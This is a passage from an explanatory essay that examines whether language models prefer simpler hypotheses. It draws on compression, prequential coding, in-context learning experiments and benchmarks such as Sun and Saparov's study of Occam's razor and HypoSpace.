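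These experiments support a flexible learner with a mild default preference over one with a fixed limit. In the second experiment, however, the penalty refers to a particular network, not to simplicity as such. It would work the same way with any default network that did well on little data, even one bigger than the network it competed with.

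## Do large language models prefer simpler explanations?

The networks in those experiments were mostly small, and each learned one narrow task. A large language model learns from a vast amount of text and can then answer questions on almost any subject, including which explanation best fits a set of facts. Its training could favor simple hypotheses about the text, and the finished model could separately favor simple explanations when someone asks for one.

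### A better predictor is a better compressor

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its training loss is the log loss used earlier to score Solomonoff's predictor, log₂(1/p) for a token that it gave probability p. Suppose a text has three tokens:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
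| First | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Second | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Third | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Whole text | 1/16 | 4 bits |

Arithmetic coding can turn these probabilities into a code. It gives every possible text a slice of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as the text's probability, and sends a number that identifies the slice. The code is at most two bits longer than the total loss. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 1/2, the loss would fall to 3 bits and the code would be shorter too.

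*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that predictors and compressors can be converted into each other, as priors and codes can. It also reports that large language models compete with standard compressors on images and audio, which they never saw in training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link between prediction and coding to Claude Shannon's work of 1948.

None of this shows that a language model prefers short hypotheses, because the training loss doesn't count the length of the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that nobody can decode the text without the model's parameters, so strictly speaking their bits should count too. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, compresses a gigabyte of text to a tenth of its size. The compressed text takes up 0.1 gigabytes, but decoding it requires the 140-gigabyte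 model. In the extreme case, a program that contains the whole text can give it a probability of 1 and compress it to zero bits without finding any pattern in it.

By this count, language models are far from parsimonious. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) contrast them with Chomskyan linguistics, which tries to explain human language with a small set of universal rules. Language models are far more complex, yet they produce human-like text and offer scientific insights that the traditional theories do not. But a huge model might still pick simple hypotheses about the particular text it is given.

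### Coding without sending the model

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, argue that training encourages models to do exactly that. Their argument uses prequential (or sequential) coding, which compresses data without sending the trained model:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained learner.
2. The sender encodes the first item using the learner's prediction, and the receiver decodes it.
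3. Both train their copies on that item. The copies stay identical, so the sender can use the improved predictions to encode the next item.
4. They repeat this to the end. The receiver then has all the data and can reproduce the trained model.

For example, suppose a learner has seen k ones among n bits and predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). On seven 1s in a row, its probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8. Their product is 1/8, so the code takes 3 bits. A learner that always assigned probability 1/2 would need 7 bits. The code is short when the learner learns quickly, and Elmoznino and colleagues argue that simple models generalize from less data.

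They then apply this to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The parameters act as the learner, and the network's internal activity encodes the hypothesis fitted to the examples so far. The total next-token loss on a sequence equals its prequential code length, so training rewards a model for reaching good hypotheses after few examples.

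To test the idea, Elmoznino and colleagues trained two versions of the same network, one to predict new items, as language models do, and the other to predict items already in its context. With short contexts, the first predicted unseen cases better, while the second overfitted, for instance by fitting complicated polynomials to 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve. With long contexts, the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that next-token training discourages overfitting, although the second network's training didn't reward generalizing.

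But the argument doesn't fully solve the problem of the uncounted model, because it doesn't count the length of the learner. A learner built to expect one particular sequence could encode it in almost no bits. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a learner trained on many different tasks can't simply memorize one of them. That rules out this extreme case, but it doesn't ensure that the learner is short or that the hypotheses it favors are simple, since those hypotheses depend on the training tasks.

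Good compression in training also doesn't guarantee good compression on a new task. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was given examples from the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight-digit codes. It predicted worse than both a small network trained on the game and a baseline that used only how often each answer had appeared in the prompt.

### Learning to prefer simple rules

If the preference comes from the training tasks, changing the tasks should change it. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used two kinds of random symbol sequences. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol in an order-1 sequence, and on the last three in an order-3 sequence. Every order-1 rule is a special case of an order-3 rule, so a network that always assumed order 3 could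 represent both kinds.

Networks trained on an equal mix of the two kinds of rule learned to tell them apart. When the prompt came from an order-1 rule, they predicted from the last symbol alone.

Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayesian arithmetic. With two symbols, an order-1 rule has two adjustable probabilities and an order-3 rule has eight. The order-3 class spreads its prior over many more possible rules, so it gives less probability to data that a simpler rule explains equally well. Each extra adjustable probability reduces the probability of the data by a factor of roughly the square root of the sequence's length. For 300 symbols, the six extra ones reduce it by a factor of roughly 300³, or 27 million to one in favor of order 1. The order-3 rule fits slightly better by chance, but this offsets only a small part of the reduction.

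The arithmetic applies only if the learner treats order 1 as a separate possibility. When Deora and colleagues trained networks only on order-3 sequences, the networks did not switch to the simpler rule for order-1 prompts. So these transformers had no general preference for the simplest sufficient rule, but learned to prefer it when trained on a mix of tasks that included simple ones.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on a problem much like the truth table with the missing rows. Each input had five to seven bits. The simple rule was to copy the first bit, and the complex rule was to take the majority of three other bits. Both rules gave the same labels for the examples in the prompt but different labels for the final case. GPT-4 tended to follow the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often.

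This is direct evidence of a preference for simplicity because it comes from a model's prediction, which is more informative than its description of its own reasoning. But the simple rule always used the first bit, so GPT-4 may just rely on whatever comes first. A tester could check this by making the simple rule copy the fourth bit instead.

### Explaining facts about invented creatures

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, got a less favorable result when they asked models to write explanations. One problem in their benchmark describes an invented world where rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The intended explanation is that dalpists are rainy. Other problems ask what kind of creature someone is, or whether one kind belongs to another.

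An answer has weak accuracy if it explains every observation, and strong accuracy if it also matches the intended hypotheses exactly. A third score, quality, measures simplicity. It takes the average number of times each hypothesis helps to explain an observation, and divides this by the same average for the intended answer. Sun and Saparov illustrate it with real animals:

| Intended answer | Times used | Longer answer | Times used |
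|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 | Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 | All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rodents are mammals | 3 | All rats are mammals | 2 |
| | | All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| | | All cats are hairy | 1 |
| Average | 3 | Average | 2 |

The longer answer explains everything but has a quality of 2/3, or 0.67.

The September 2025 version tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With one hypothesis to find and a single level of creatures, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Problems with several hypotheses became much harder as the tree of creatures grew taller:

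| Levels in the tree | Facts given, on average | Hypotheses to find, on average | Results, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | Accuracy above 80% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 3.5 | Accuracy below 50%, except for GPT-4o |
| 3 | 25.5 | 4.6 | Lower accuracy and quality |
| 4 | 46.8 | 6.6 | Weak accuracy at least 20%, with very low strong accuracy and quality |

Eight worked examples of the same size as the problem improved the results on the taller trees, but easier examples made little difference.

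Sun and Saparov later expanded the study to seven models, including o3 and GPT-5.4, and retitled it *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* GPT-4o classified the errors, and the most common one at every height was adding unnecessary hypotheses, such as "every dropant is rainy" when the answer already said that every gomper is rainy and dropants are gompers. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, so the scores describe earlier systems.

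The results show that the models often gave needlessly long answers, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models prefer simpler explanations. An answer that fails to explain the observations gets a quality of zero, so low average quality partly reflects these failures. If only 20% of answers explain everything, the average quality can't be much above 0.2, even if all of those answers are as simple as possible. At least one of the prompts also included an instruction to explain all the observations, but not to use the fewest hypotheses.

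The benchmark also builds in the assumption that simpler is better. The rule "dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, though the observations include no gergit. A model that said only that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy would be more cautious, but it would score lower because the designers chose one general rule as the hidden answer. Sun and Saparov justify their measure as a stand-in for probability, but their justification presupposes Occam's razor because it assumes a prior that favors theories with fewer axioms.

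The measure agreed with the majority of three human raters on 79% of questions, compared with 51% for length alone. But the raters were told to pick a concise hypothesis, so this shows that the measure captures conciseness, but not whether people would prefer concise hypotheses without that instruction.

### Do models overlook the complex alternatives?

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 for many hypotheses instead of one. The problems were small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits. In one, the models had to work out which Boolean formula links the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring. The models often gave valid answers, but as the number of possibilities grew, they kept returning to the same few.

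Suppose 100 hypotheses fit the evidence and a model gives five of them 95% of the probability. In 100 attempts it will find, on average, at most those five and five others. Even if all its answers are valid, it will miss at least 90% of the possibilities on average.

The models' repetition shows a strong inductive bias, but doesn't by itself show what kind. Chen and colleagues also report that many models over-produced the less complex hypotheses. This suggests a preference for simplicity, which is hard to reconcile with the title of Sun and Saparov's first version. On the Boolean problems, skipping complex hypotheses may be sensible, because the scoring can count "x" and "x and (x or y)" as different answers although they always give the same output.

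Work from 2026 adds little direct evidence about simplicity. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of how language models reason towards explanations, concludes that this ability is still at an early stage and suggests training models to value parsimony. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses pairs of explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end. Writers made one explanation in each pair wrong with as few changes as possible, so the choice depends on plausibility, not length.

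*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) studies "explaining away", which is easy to mistake for Occam's razor. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each have an independent 10% chance of having wet the lawn, and nothing else could have. If the lawn is wet, there is a 53% chance that the sprinkler was on. If we then learn that it rained, that chance drops back to 10%. Most of the models showed this effect strongly, while people showed it only weakly. A model that reasons this way will often settle for one cause where two are possible, but ordinary probability is enough to explain that, without any preference for simplicity.

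### If a capable system gave needlessly complex explanations

If a future system predicted extremely well but often gave explanations with unnecessary parts, this would show that it doesn't apply Occam's razor to what it writes. It might also count against the claim that capable systems need the razor, depending on what the extra parts do.

An unnecessary hypothesis can be harmless. "Every gomper is rainy, and every dropant is rainy" makes the same predictions as the first half alone, since dropants are gompers. A system could add any number of such redundancies without making more errors. Some of the models in Sun and Saparov's tests instead offered an observation, such as "Shirley is a borpin", as its own explanation. That explains the observation perfectly but predicts nothing about anyone else, so a system that relied on such hypotheses would not be capable.

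A model's written explanation may also differ from the hypothesis behind its predictions. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that features of a neural network's architecture force it to model its data simply. If that is right, a network could model its data simply and still write rambling explanations, perhaps because it learned to write from people who ramble. Conversely, a model could imitate the concise explanations in its training text without basing its predictions on a simple hypothesis.

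Testers looking for a counterexample to the claim that a capable AI must use Occam's razor would therefore have to examine a system's predictions. Deora and colleagues examined GPT-4's predictions and found that it favored the simpler rule.
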